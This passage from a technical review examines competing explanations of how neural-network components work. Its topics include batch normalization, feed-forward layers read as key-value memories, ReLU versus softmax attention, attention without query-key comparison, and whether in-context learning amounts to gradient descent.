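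They also replaced division by the standard deviation with division by other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. With these variants, the layers' inputs shifted more than they did without normalization, but the networks trained about as well as with batch normalization, and the loss was smoothed to a similar degree. This is more evidence against the 2015 account. It supports the smoothness account only by correlation, because every variant that trained well also smoothed the loss. Testing that account would require a variant that either trains well or smooths the loss, but not both.

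*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) later questioned the measurements themselves. It computed each update from the whole dataset and assessed smoothness along the training path by measuring the gradient's change over the length of one actual step. Batch normalization did not improve this smoothness on the architecture examined. For a deep linear network, the paper also measured over 30 times the step length, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, and obtained results consistent with theirs. Whether the loss counts as smoother thus seems to depend on the distance over which the gradient's change is measured, and the objection is limited to whole-dataset training on particular networks.

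*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests another possible explanation. Batch normalization may help because it separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, so training can adjust each on its own. Weight normalization makes the same separation without batch statistics and speeds up training in a similar way.

All of these accounts are meant to explain faster or more stable training, but batch normalization does not always provide that. Santurkar and colleagues left residual networks out of their experiments because residual connections seem to bring several of the same benefits. Greff and colleagues had already trained 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet with and without batch normalization. Removing it did not slow training, and the final training error was lower. But the share of new images for which the right class was not among the network's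 top five predictions rose from 7.17% to 9.40%. In those networks, the benefit of batch normalization was better generalisation. Santurkar and colleagues offer only a conjecture about this benefit, which is that a smoother loss may lead training to flatter minima, which many researchers believe generalise better.

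## 2019 to 2023: feed-forward layers as memory, and attention without queries and keys

From 2019, researchers applied the same method to the two main layers of the transformer. In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) argued that feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters and are probably as important as attention. Most explanations of the transformer's success had credited attention, because it lets a network use distant parts of a text. Sukhbaatar and colleagues rewrote a feed-forward layer as a form of attention over stored vectors, then built a transformer with no separate feed-forward layers.

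### From a feed-forward layer to attention

The feed-forward layer in their derivation applies ReLU, the function that sets negative entries to zero, between its two matrices, and adds constants (biases) after each multiplication. Let x be a token's vector, kᵢ row i of the first matrix, vᵢ column i of the second, and bᵢ and c the biases. Multiplying a matrix by a vector is the same as adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by one entry of the vector, so

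FF(x) = ReLU(k₁·x + b₁)v₁ + ReLU(k₂·x + b₂)v₂ + … + c.

This is the same function written differently. It resembles attention, with x as the query, the rows kᵢ as keys and the columns vᵢ as values. However, these keys and values are parameters fixed by training, whereas an attention layer computes its keys and values from the input tokens. The coefficients on the values also don't sum to one.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues made them sum to one by dropping the biases and replacing ReLU with softmax:

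y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where (a₁, a₂, …) = softmax(k₁·x, k₂·x, …).

Replacing ReLU with softmax changes the function the layer computes. Suppose a layer has keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) with values 3 and 5. For x = (2, −1), the scores are 2 and −1, so the ReLU layer returns 2×3 + 0×5 = 6 and the softmax layer returns about 3.1. Doubling x doubles the ReLU output to 12, but the softmax output only falls to about 3.0. For x = (−1, −1), both scores are −1, so the ReLU layer returns 0, while the softmax layer weights the two values equally and returns 4. A softmax layer always returns a weighted average of its values, even when no key matches the input.

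The last step moves the keys and values into the attention layer and deletes the feed-forward layer. Each attention head now computes one softmax over the tokens it can attend to and a set of stored key-value pairs, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues call persistent vectors because they are the same for every text. The merged layer applies both operations to the same input at once, whereas a standard transformer applies the feed-forward layer to the attention layer's output. The tokens and stored vectors also share a total weight of one, so more weight on the stored vectors leaves less for the tokens.

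| Step | Same function? |
|---|---|
| Write the layer as a weighted sum of columns | Yes |
| Call the input a query, the rows keys and the columns values | Yes, only the names change |
| Drop the biases | No, though the effect is usually small |
| Replace ReLU with softmax | No |
| Move the keys and values into the attention layer | No |

### The all-attention network

Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained this "all-attention" network on Wikipedia text and compared its results with published scores. For predicting single characters, they compared it with a transformer that also had adaptive span, a feature that lets each head learn how far back to look. They measured performance in bits per character, where lower is better. Their large character model had 36 layers, with eight heads per layer and 2,048 persistent vectors per head.

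| Test | All-attention network | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| enwik8, small (bits per character) | 1.01, 39 million parameters | 1.02, 39 million |
| enwik8, large | 0.98, 114 million | 0.98, 209 million |
| text8, small | 1.11, 38 million | 1.11, 38 million |
| text8, large | 1.08, 114 million | 1.07, 209 million |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity, whole words) | 20.6, 133 million | 24.0, 151 million |

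At the small size, the two designs perform equally well with the same number of parameters. At the large size, the all-attention network does about as well with little more than half as many. A transformer can therefore reach standard scores on these tasks without separate feed-forward layers. The lead on WikiText-103 is harder to interpret because the comparison model, Transformer-XL, lacked adaptive span, so the persistent vectors may not account for all of the lead.

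In ablations on text8, the large model did poorly without any persistent vectors. This is weak evidence that the network needs a memory, because removing the vectors also removed about two thirds of its parameters. Another variant kept the feed-forward layer but replaced its ReLU with softmax. It did worse than the all-attention network, and Sukhbaatar and colleagues concluded that switching to softmax is not enough on its own. But this variant had 24 layers instead of 36, to keep the number of parameters equal, and they did not train a ReLU version of the same shape, so the result doesn't show how the switch alone affects performance.

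### ReLU against softmax

In *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a translation model with six encoder and six decoder layers on about 153,000 German–English sentence pairs. They then trained it again with softmax in place of ReLU in the feed-forward layers and everything else unchanged. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 34.22 to 33.08.

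They attributed the problem to the softmax output being too small. With ReLU, the layer's output had 27% of the variance of the vector that the residual connection adds it to. With softmax it had 1%, so the layer barely changed that vector. Adding layer normalisation after the softmax to rescale the output raised the variance ratio to 34% and the BLEU score to 34.21.

Shen and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers and key-value memories are equivalent once the memory includes layer normalisation. "Equivalent" here means the two designs reach the same score when trained separately. With the same weights they give different outputs, so neither is an exact rewriting of the other. Shen and colleagues also didn't test the ReLU model with the added normalisation, which might have improved it too.

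ReLU and normalised softmax no longer score alike when layers are wide. In tests with 32 to 4,096 key-value pairs, ReLU scored higher at 3,072 and 4,096. The paper's explanation is that softmax makes the pairs compete. In the trained softmax layers, the top 0.2% of pairs received more than 85% of the weight. The others received little gradient, and their values became alike. Many language models have feed-forward layers wider than any in this test. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each has 9,216 pairs. At that size, switching from ReLU to softmax probably does affect performance, although all of these scores come from translation.

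### Looking inside trained feed-forward layers

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, accept that the all-attention network works, but argue that its success reveals little about what feed-forward layers do in an ordinary transformer. This objection would apply even if the switch to softmax did not hurt performance.

The algebra doesn't settle it either, because a much wider class of layers can be written as memories. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem by Irie and colleagues about any linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training step adds to the weight matrix W the product of that step's input xₙ and an error signal eₙ. For a new input x, the output is therefore

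xW = xW₀ + (x·x₁)e₁ + (x·x₂)e₂ + …,

where W₀ is the matrix before training. This is an exact key-value memory whose keys are the training inputs and whose values are the errors. It applies equally to the matrices that compute queries and keys in an attention layer, so being expressible as a memory does not set feed-forward layers apart. It also gives each matrix in a feed-forward layer a list of stored items quite different from the rows and columns that Sukhbaatar and colleagues treat as keys and values.

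Geva and colleagues kept the rows and columns and studied what they represented in a trained language model. The model had 247 million parameters and 16 layers, each with 4,096 key-value pairs. They sampled ten keys from each layer. For each key, they ran the model on every sentence opening in the model's training text and collected the 25 that activated the key most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that at least three of the 25 shared.

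They found at least one pattern for every one of the 160 keys, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the collected openings fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, shared topics became more common, such as television shows for a key in layer 16. In a larger check on 1,600 keys, removing the last word of an opening changed a key's activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with this shift.

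Geva and colleagues did not run a control for the annotation using arbitrary directions in place of keys. The 25 openings were the ones whose vectors had the largest dot products with a single key, so the reasoning that three random sentences would rarely share a pattern does not directly apply to them. Similar texts tend to have similar vectors, so even an arbitrary direction might collect openings with something in common.

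They multiplied each value by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final vector, to find the next token it made most likely. They then compared that token with the one that followed the opening that most activated the matching key. The two almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, but agreement rose to 3.5% above layer 10. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the connection is real, but by this measure more than 96% of the pairs even in the upper layers don't link a pattern to its continuation. The test is strict, since it compares only one token from each side, and it assumes that all layers represent tokens in the same way. Among the 100 values with the most confident predictions, 46 matched the continuation of at least one of their key's top 50 openings.

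The model also rarely retrieves one item at a time. On 4,000 new openings, between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer were active at once. In every layer, the combined output's top token differed from the top token of every individual value in at least 68% of cases. The exceptions often involved very common words such as "the", or very short openings. When adding a layer's output changed the model's top prediction, the new prediction was usually a token that neither the earlier layers nor the new one had ranked first. Geva and colleagues describe this as gradual refinement, much as Greff and colleagues had described residual networks.

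Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, give a reason to expect such mixing. Suppose a layer stores N pairs whose keys are random vectors of d entries, and the query equals one of the keys. That key's own dot product is about d. The other dot products are smaller, roughly √d in size, and ReLU removes the half that are negative. Squaring and adding the rest gives a ratio of noise to signal of about

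N/(2d).

The layers that Geva and colleagues studied have N = 4,096 and d = 1,024, so the noise would have twice the power of the signal. With the exponential weights of softmax attention, at their usual scaling, the noise-to-signal power ratio is about N/exp(2√d − 2), which is practically zero for the same sizes. A ReLU layer with random keys would therefore be poor at retrieving single items. Training can choose better keys, so the calculation is weaker evidence about real layers.

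Zhong and colleagues suggest that the imprecision may be useful because it lets a layer store many unrelated facts in the same vectors. They present this as a hypothesis and cite one experiment, by Anthropic, in which a sharper activation function made single units easier to interpret but lowered accuracy on trivia questions.

### Later evidence on the memory account

The account became a standard way to describe feed-forward layers. *MemoryLLM* (2026) summarises a line of follow-up work, including reports of "knowledge neurons" that store particular facts. It also describes MoLE (2025), a network with many alternative feed-forward layers, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. Most of MoLE's experts can be trained on the current token's initial vector alone. Such an expert gives the same output wherever the token occurs, so it is a lookup table. The router still needs context,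 and MoLE relies heavily on some ordinary shared experts.

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested how interpretable single key-value pairs are in newer models. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that splits a layer's activity into features meant to be easier to understand. In one test, a language model summarised the texts that activate a unit, then used the summary to predict where else the unit would be active. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the original key-value pairs scored 0.71 and the sparse autoencoder scored 0.78.

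But a randomly initialised baseline scored 0.68. The gap was wider in Llama-3.1-8B, where the pairs scored 0.75 and the baseline 0.66. Much of what this test measures is therefore present before any training, which adds to the doubt about the annotations in the earlier study. When one author examined 50 pairs from Gemma by hand, 36 showed no clear pattern, six followed superficial features and eight followed concepts. In the 2020 study, all 160 keys had shown some pattern. The two studies used different models and standards, and a pattern in three texts out of 25 is easier to find than a clear pattern overall.

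Ye and colleagues also edited the pairs to change one attribute of an entity, such as a country's capital, but only about 1% of the edits succeeded. If one pair held one fact, such edits should work far more often. Sparse autoencoder features did no better, so the editing method may be partly responsible for the low success rate.

A weaker version of the account is that feed-forward layers as a whole do most of the memorising. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested this by freezing parts of small transformers at their random starting values and training the rest. They searched for good training settings for each variant. One task was to memorise 262,144 arbitrary pairs, and another was to read up to 30 key-value pairs in a text and return the value for a given key.

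| What stays at its random starting value | Memorising training pairs | Retrieving from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Feed-forward layers | 19% | 100% |
| Query and key matrices | 69% | 97% |
| Attention weights, identical for every input | 67% | 11% |

Freezing the feed-forward layers ruined memorisation and left retrieval intact, while fixing the attention weights had nearly the opposite effect. This pattern is better evidence than a drop on a single task, because a general loss of capacity would have hurt both tasks. Storage per trainable parameter also fell when the feed-forward layers were frozen, from 2.98 bits to 1.13, so halving the number of trainable parameters does not fully explain the loss of memorisation.

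Attention contributes to memorising too. Freezing the query and key matrices reduced the number of trainable parameters by only 8% but lowered memorisation by 31 percentage points. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers work together, and they don't assign particular facts to particular units.

*Private Memorization Editing* (2025) studied GPT-Neo, a larger model with 2.7 billion parameters trained on ordinary text, and measured how much each layer added to the final vector while the model reproduced memorised emails. Attention and feed-forward layers contributed about equally in the first 20 transformer blocks, and feed-forward layers contributed more in later blocks. This is consistent with the weaker account, but a large contribution doesn't show that the layer stored the information, because that contribution may depend on what attention had already retrieved.

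### Attention with ReLU

Shen and colleagues also tried the reverse substitution, replacing softmax with ReLU in attention, but training failed. A feed-forward layer has a fixed number of key-value pairs, while attention has one for each token in view, so without softmax the variance of its output grows with the length of the text. Dividing the weights by a multiple of √(n/2), where n is the length, made training possible but gave a BLEU score of 33.19, against 34.22 for softmax.

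Adding two terms to the training loss closed the gap, raising the score to 34.56. One term penalises weights that don't sum to one, and the other limits how evenly the weights may spread. Because the added loss pushes the network towards normalisation, this result doesn't show that normalisation is unnecessary. On whole documents, the advantage of ReLU grew with length up to 1,024 tokens and then shrank. ReLU scored 31.22 against 31.19 for texts of up to 128 tokens, 32.89 against 31.74 for up to 1,024, and 32.58 against 31.89 for up to 2,048.

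*Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) found that, in image transformers, dividing the ReLU weights by the sequence length was enough to approach or match softmax without such a loss. This result, like the good score Zhao and colleagues measured for Softpick, counts against the view that attention works because its weights sum to one.

Networks with equal scores can still differ internally. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) trained single-layer models on a task with a special trigger token. At positions other than the trigger, the softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. The ReLU model reached comparable accuracy with almost no attention on the first token. Softmax weights must sum to one, while ReLU weights can all be zero, as in the example with x = (−1, −1). A researcher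 who retrained the model with ReLU and assumed the original worked the same way would have missed the sink.

### Attention without queries and keys

All these variants still compare a query with keys. The terms "query" and "key" suggest that attention looks up stored items by their content. Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) tested in *Synthesizer* whether a transformer needs that comparison. Their test goes further than the later work of Karbevski and Mijoski, who removed the query matrix but still compared the contents of tokens with each other.

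Apart from a scaling factor, a standard attention layer computes softmax(QKᵀ)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values. Tay and colleagues replaced QKᵀ in two main ways. In the "dense" version, a small network computes from each token's vector alone how much weight that token should give to every position. In the "random" version, the layer uses the same matrix R of scores for every text and outputs softmax(R)V. Only the starting values of R are random, and training then adjusts them.

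| Task | Standard | Dense | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 27.67 | 27.43 | 27.27 |
| English–French translation (BLEU) | 41.57 | 41.39 | 41.12 |
| Dialogue (ROUGE-L) | 13.38 | 15.22 | 15.00 |
| Summarisation (ROUGE-L) | 35.77 | 33.70 | 33.10 |
| Language modelling (perplexity, lower is better) | 38.21 | 40.88 | 40.60 |
| GLUE, language understanding | 83.5 | 72.0 | 75.1 |
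| SuperGLUE, harder language understanding | 70.3 | 58.5 | 61.1 |

ROUGE-L, like BLEU, measures overlap with a human text. Performance was nearly unchanged on translation and rose on dialogue. It fell somewhat on language modelling and summarisation, and sharply on the two language-understanding collections. The models for language modelling had 53 to 58 million parameters, compared with 70 million in the standard model, which may explain part of the loss on that task.

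The large drop on GLUE may be because many of its tasks require judging how two sentences relate. The model receives both sentences as one text, so self-attention has to compare them. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 76.9 to 59.2 with the random version. It fell only from 92.2 to 91.2 on classifying the sentiment of a single sentence, which needs no such comparison. Content-based comparison thus seems to matter when the task requires comparing parts of the input.

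In the translation experiments, Tay and colleagues replaced only self-attention, which operates within each language. They kept cross-attention, which connects the output to the source sentence, and report that in most cases they could not replace it with a simpler form. The translation models without self-attention queries and keys therefore still matched output words to source words by content.

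Learning the mixing weights also improved results. When Tay and colleagues left R at its random starting values, the English–German translation score fell to 23.89 and perplexity rose to 50.52. In the language model, the trained R covered a window of nearby tokens, similar to the pattern in the standard model. Some standard attention may therefore do little more than mix neighbouring tokens, although the similar pattern doesn't prove that the two models use a similar mechanism.

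Adding the query-key scores back alongside the random matrix beat the standard model on translation and both understanding collections. On the two collections it scored 84.1 and 72.2, and also beat a standard model enlarged to about the same size. Query-key comparison is therefore useful even where a network can work without it. On dialogue, however, both simple versions did better than the combinations.

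Fixing the attention weights removes both the training of the query and key matrices and the dependence of attention on the input. Dong and colleagues separated the two by also testing a model with random query and key matrices that never change. This model still compares tokens, and the layers below can learn vectors that produce useful scores. It retrieved the right value 97% of the time, compared with 11% for the model with fixed attention weights. Retrieval therefore needs a comparison that depends on the input, but the matrices that perform it need not be trained. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was about 16 for the standard model, 22 with frozen queries and keys, and 42 with fixed weights. Dong and colleagues call the middle result competitive, though it is about a third higher than the standard model's.

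These comparisons all use retrained models. They show that a transformer can translate well without self-attention that compares contents, at least at 60 to 70 million parameters. They don't show that a standard translation model ignores its queries and keys, since retraining lets the other layers compensate. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) addresses that question by putting constant attention matrices into trained models with frozen weights. Its hypothesis was that performance should drop sharply if the models rely heavily on attention.

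The choice of constant affects the result, as the choice of replacement does in other ablations. Dong and colleagues note that the constants in that study came from the models' own attention on a reference collection of texts, and that constants made without such texts performed poorly. A constant taken from a model's own attention preserves its regular patterns, such as attending to the previous token. The drop in performance therefore measures how much the model gains from adjusting attention to each text, which is only part of what attention does.

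## 2022 to 2025: attention layers as gradient descent

Comparing tokens by content is also central to *in-context learning*, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review. A large model will usually label the new review correctly, although its weights don't change. The examples can influence the answer only through attention, because no other part of a transformer moves information between tokens.

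From 2022, several groups proposed that attention layers learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent. On this account, the procedure that engineers use to train a network also runs inside it during a single pass over the prompt. The claim can mean that some choice of weights would make an attention layer take a gradient step, or that training finds such weights. Algebra can prove the first, but the second requires experiments on trained networks.

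### One gradient step written as attention

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, study prompts made of numbers instead of words. Each prompt has its own hidden linear rule. It gives N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) of the rule, and the network must predict y for a new input x. The usual way to solve such a problem is to fit a linear model Wx by reducing the loss

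L(W) = (1/2N) Σ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖².

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = (η/N) Σ (yᵢ − Wxᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

If W starts at zero, the prediction for the new input after this step is

ΔW x = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

Apart from the factor η/N, this is linear attention with the inputs as keys, the labels as values and the new input as the query. The earlier example of linear attention can therefore be read as a regression problem with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), labels 3 and 5, and new input (2, 1). With η = 2 and N = 2, one gradient step moves the weights from (0, 0) to (3, 5), which is the running sum from that example. The prediction for (2, 1) is 11, as before.

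To build this into a transformer layer, von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its label into one token, (xⱼ, yⱼ), and give the new input the label 0. The query and key matrices keep only the x part of each token. The value matrix computes the model's error, Wxᵢ − yᵢ, and the output matrix multiplies by η/N. The residual connection then adds the result to each token, which changes its label to yⱼ − ΔW xⱼ. In the example, the labels 3 and 5 both become 0, and the new input's label becomes −11, so flipping its sign gives the prediction, 11.

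Each example's label is now the part of the original label that the linear model does not yet predict. A second layer with the same weights therefore takes a second gradient step, and K layers take K steps. The network never stores W, because changing the labels has the same effect on the loss as changing the model.

This proves that suitable weights exist. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) stresses that although transformers can implement many algorithms, each requires particular weights, which training may not reach.

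### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated tasks, each with ten noiseless examples of a rule that takes ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with the constructed layer, whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. On another 10,000 tasks, the two layers had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions. Their outputs also changed in almost exactly the same way when the new input changed.

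Two layers can behave alike and still compute differently, so the researchers also compared the weights. A layer's function depends on its weights only through two matrix products, and multiplying one product by a constant while dividing the other by it leaves the function unchanged. After the researchers corrected for that constant, the trained products matched the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer failed in the same way as a gradient step tuned for smaller inputs. When they applied each layer 50 times, with every update scaled by 0.75, both losses fell along the same curve.

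Few accounts of what a layer computes have such direct evidence, which here includes the weights themselves. But a single linear attention layer can do little more than weight the labels by dot products, so training has few other solutions to find. Von Oswald and colleagues suspect that such a layer can do no better than a gradient step. Even the best single step solves the task poorly, removing only about half of the expected squared error for tasks drawn this way, although ten noiseless examples determine a ten-dimensional rule exactly.

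The match was less simple in deeper networks. Stacks of linear attention layers outperformed the same number of gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues then described a variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x,

where the columns of X are the example inputs. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so one learning rate suits all directions better. GD++ fitted the deeper networks almost perfectly. For five layers, however, the researchers had to fit a separate η and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now raised the loss.

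They adopted GD++ after plain gradient descent failed to fit, so its fit is weaker evidence than the single-layer result. But ten numbers are few compared with the weights of five layers, and the fit held fairly well on inputs unlike those in training.

The match also worsened as the networks became more like ordinary transformers. A softmax layer with one head could not match a gradient step. Two heads did much better because one can subtract an unwanted offset from the other's output, and the trained weights showed this cancellation. Layer normalisation reduced the match. When inputs and labels arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network first learned to copy each label next to its input, then matched one gradient step, not two.

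In another experiment, a feed-forward layer before the attention layer let the transformer fit sine curves. The transformer behaved much like a small network whose last layer takes one gradient step, which suggests how the gradient-descent account might extend beyond linear rules. Von Oswald and colleagues say their findings are limited to small transformers and simple regression, and that gradient descent may be one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning.

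### From regression to language models

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the account to language models trained on ordinary text. They approximated attention by removing the softmax. The running sum of key-value products then splits into a part from the demonstrations (the worked examples in the prompt) and a part from the rest of the prompt, so that the output for a query q is

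(W₀ + ΔW)q, where ΔW = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ over the demonstration tokens.

Gradient descent also changes a matrix by adding products of two vectors, an error signal and an input. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit finetuning, meaning further training on the demonstrations.

The algebra provides little support for this. A gradient is the derivative of a loss, and the formula doesn't specify one. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the values are the errors of a specific model on a specific task. If any values were allowed, as they are here, every linear attention layer would count as performing gradient descent, whatever it had learned.

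The case thus depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues gave two pretrained models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, up to 32 demonstrations for each of six classification tasks. They compared the results with finetuning on the same demonstrations. To make the two comparable, they finetuned only the key and value matrices, taking one step per example in the order of the prompt.

In-context learning correctly answered 85.6% of the test items that finetuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89.4% in the larger. The cosine similarity between the changes that the two procedures made to the attention layers' output averaged 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, compared with about zero for random changes. Attention scores with demonstrations in the prompt were more similar to those of the finetuned model than to those of the original, with similarities of 0.44 and 0.34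 in the smaller model.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. In the smaller model, average accuracy was 55.4% without demonstrations, 64.2% after finetuning and 75.5% with demonstrations in the prompt. Two procedures whose accuracy differs by 11 points are unlikely to be the same algorithm. An accurate learner will also get most items right in almost any subset. On one set of film reviews, in-context learning was right on 91.8% of the items that finetuning had corrected and on 92.7% of all items. Comparison with random changes is also an easy test to pass, since any two changes that improve a model on the same task may share a direction, however they arise.

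Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new variant of attention. Some versions of gradient descent use momentum, a sum of earlier gradients in which older ones count less. They applied momentum to the attention values and found that it improved performance. But summing earlier values this way also mixes neighbouring tokens, as Canon layers do, and this could improve performance whether or not attention performs gradient descent.

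### Untrained networks as a control

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and added a control that Dai and colleagues had not used, a network with random weights. Language models acquire in-context learning through training, so this network doesn't have it. If the similarity scores measure a shared algorithm, it should score lower than a trained network.

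| Task | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| SST5 (film reviews, five grades) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| MR (film reviews) | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| CB (does one text imply another) | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The scores are cosine similarities between the changes in attention output, and on average they are the same for both models. A second measure, which compares changes in attention scores, averaged 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the other, though most of that gap came from one task.

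These scores are lower than the original ones because Deutch and colleagues corrected the measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each output to length 1 before taking differences, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Let z, of length 1, be the output without demonstrations, and let r and r′ be two unrelated random changes of length √3. Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so z + r and z + r′ both have length 2. After rescaling, their differences from z are (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2, which both have length 1 and have a dot product of 1/4. Two unrelated changes can therefore score 0.25, which is higher than either average in the original study. Without rescaling, the smaller model's average over six tasks fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

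Deutch and colleagues also give a structural reason to doubt the account. Demonstrations can change a layer's output only through the layers below it. In finetuning, a layer's update depends on a gradient that comes down through all the layers above it, and a single forward pass cannot send that information down. They designed a version of gradient descent that avoids this problem by updating each layer from the error in its own next-token prediction. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second. The scores are still low, and the new method's larger updates may explain part of the rise.

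None of this contradicts the regression experiments. Deutch and colleagues point out that von Oswald and colleagues' gradient is for a small linear model implied by the prompt, while Dai and colleagues' gradient is for the whole transformer. The two claims have little in common beyond the name. The similarity measures also assume that every layer takes a gradient step, so they could miss a mechanism that involves only some of the layers.

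Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent from the claim that any pretrained model works this way. They argue that evidence for the first claim gives little support to the second, because the regression networks are trained on the same kind of task they are tested on, while language models are trained only to continue ordinary text.

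The tasks may also differ in kind. A regression prompt contains everything needed to find the rule, whereas a language model may use a few labelled reviews mainly to identify which familiar task to perform. If so, wrong labels should do little harm, but gradient descent would learn from them. The evidence is mixed. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones without a dramatic loss of performance, and that Wei and colleagues later found that larger models do learn from switched labels.

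Some of Shen and colleagues' other objections are less convincing. They point out that the constructed query and key matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of the language model LLaMA-7B, whose actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But multiplying both matrices by the same rotation fills in the zeros without changing the attention scores. For this reason, von Oswald and colleagues compared products of matrices instead of single entries. Shen and colleagues also note that the construction scales its output by 1/N, where N is the number of examples, and that a fixed matrix can't depend on N. But softmax attention divides by a total that grows with N, so it may supply part of this factor.

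Shen and colleagues' argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the gradients, so the order of the examples makes no difference, but LLaMA-7B's predictions varied when the researchers put the same eight demonstrations in ten different orders. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent on one example at a time also depends on order, and that Dai and colleagues had used this version. The argument therefore rules out only the batch version. In direct comparisons on LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and finetuning changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence of in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

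### A rival that makes a different prediction

Similarity to gradient descent is easier to interpret when a second algorithm provides a comparison. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, tested one. Write X now for the matrix whose rows are the example inputs, and S for XᵀX. The exact solution of the regression problem requires the inverse of S. Iterative Newton, a second-order method, approaches that inverse through a series of estimates:

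Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ.

When S is a single number s, the error of an estimate m is 1 − sm. One iteration of Newton's method changes the error to 1 − s(2m − sm²), which equals (1 − sm)². Each iteration squares the error, so an error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.0625, then about 0.004. Gradient descent multiplies the error by the same factor at every step. If that factor is 0.5, an error of 0.5 becomes 0.25, then 0.125, then 0.0625. The total number of gradient descent steps needed to match Newton's method therefore about doubles with each further Newton iteration.

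Gradient descent and Newton's iteration reach the same solution, so a network's final accuracy can't show which one it resembles. They differ in how fast the error would fall from layer to layer, and in how well they handle inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of S to the smallest, measures this unevenness. The number of gradient steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number, while the number of Newton iterations grows only with its logarithm.

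Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with ordinary softmax attention on rules with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and trained a separate output layer on each layer's vectors to see what the network could predict at each depth. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The number of gradient steps needed to match the network's predictions grew exponentially with depth, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

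In the second test, half of the directions had 100 times the variance of the others, and the directions changed from prompt to prompt so that the network could not learn one fixed correction. The transformer still matched the result of 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as when all directions had equal variance. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. This rules out the simple account in which each of the 12 layers takes one plain gradient step.

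The result does not establish that the network runs Newton's method. BFGS, which also uses curvature, matched the network about as well, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations. But that construction performs one iteration per layer, while each trained layer progressed by about three iterations, so the trained network must work differently. The comparison also covers only the predictions at each depth, which many different internal procedures could produce.

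The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Fu and colleagues accept a proof by Mahankali and colleagues that a gradient step is optimal for a single linear attention layer, and their claim is about deeper networks. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that deeper networks depart from plain gradient descent, and GD++ corrects for curvature. In 2024, Vladymyrov and colleagues found that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order speed. Fu and colleagues cite this in support of their view, but a defender of gradient descent could cite it too. The experiments provide stronger evidence about how fast the error falls than about what the algorithm should be called.

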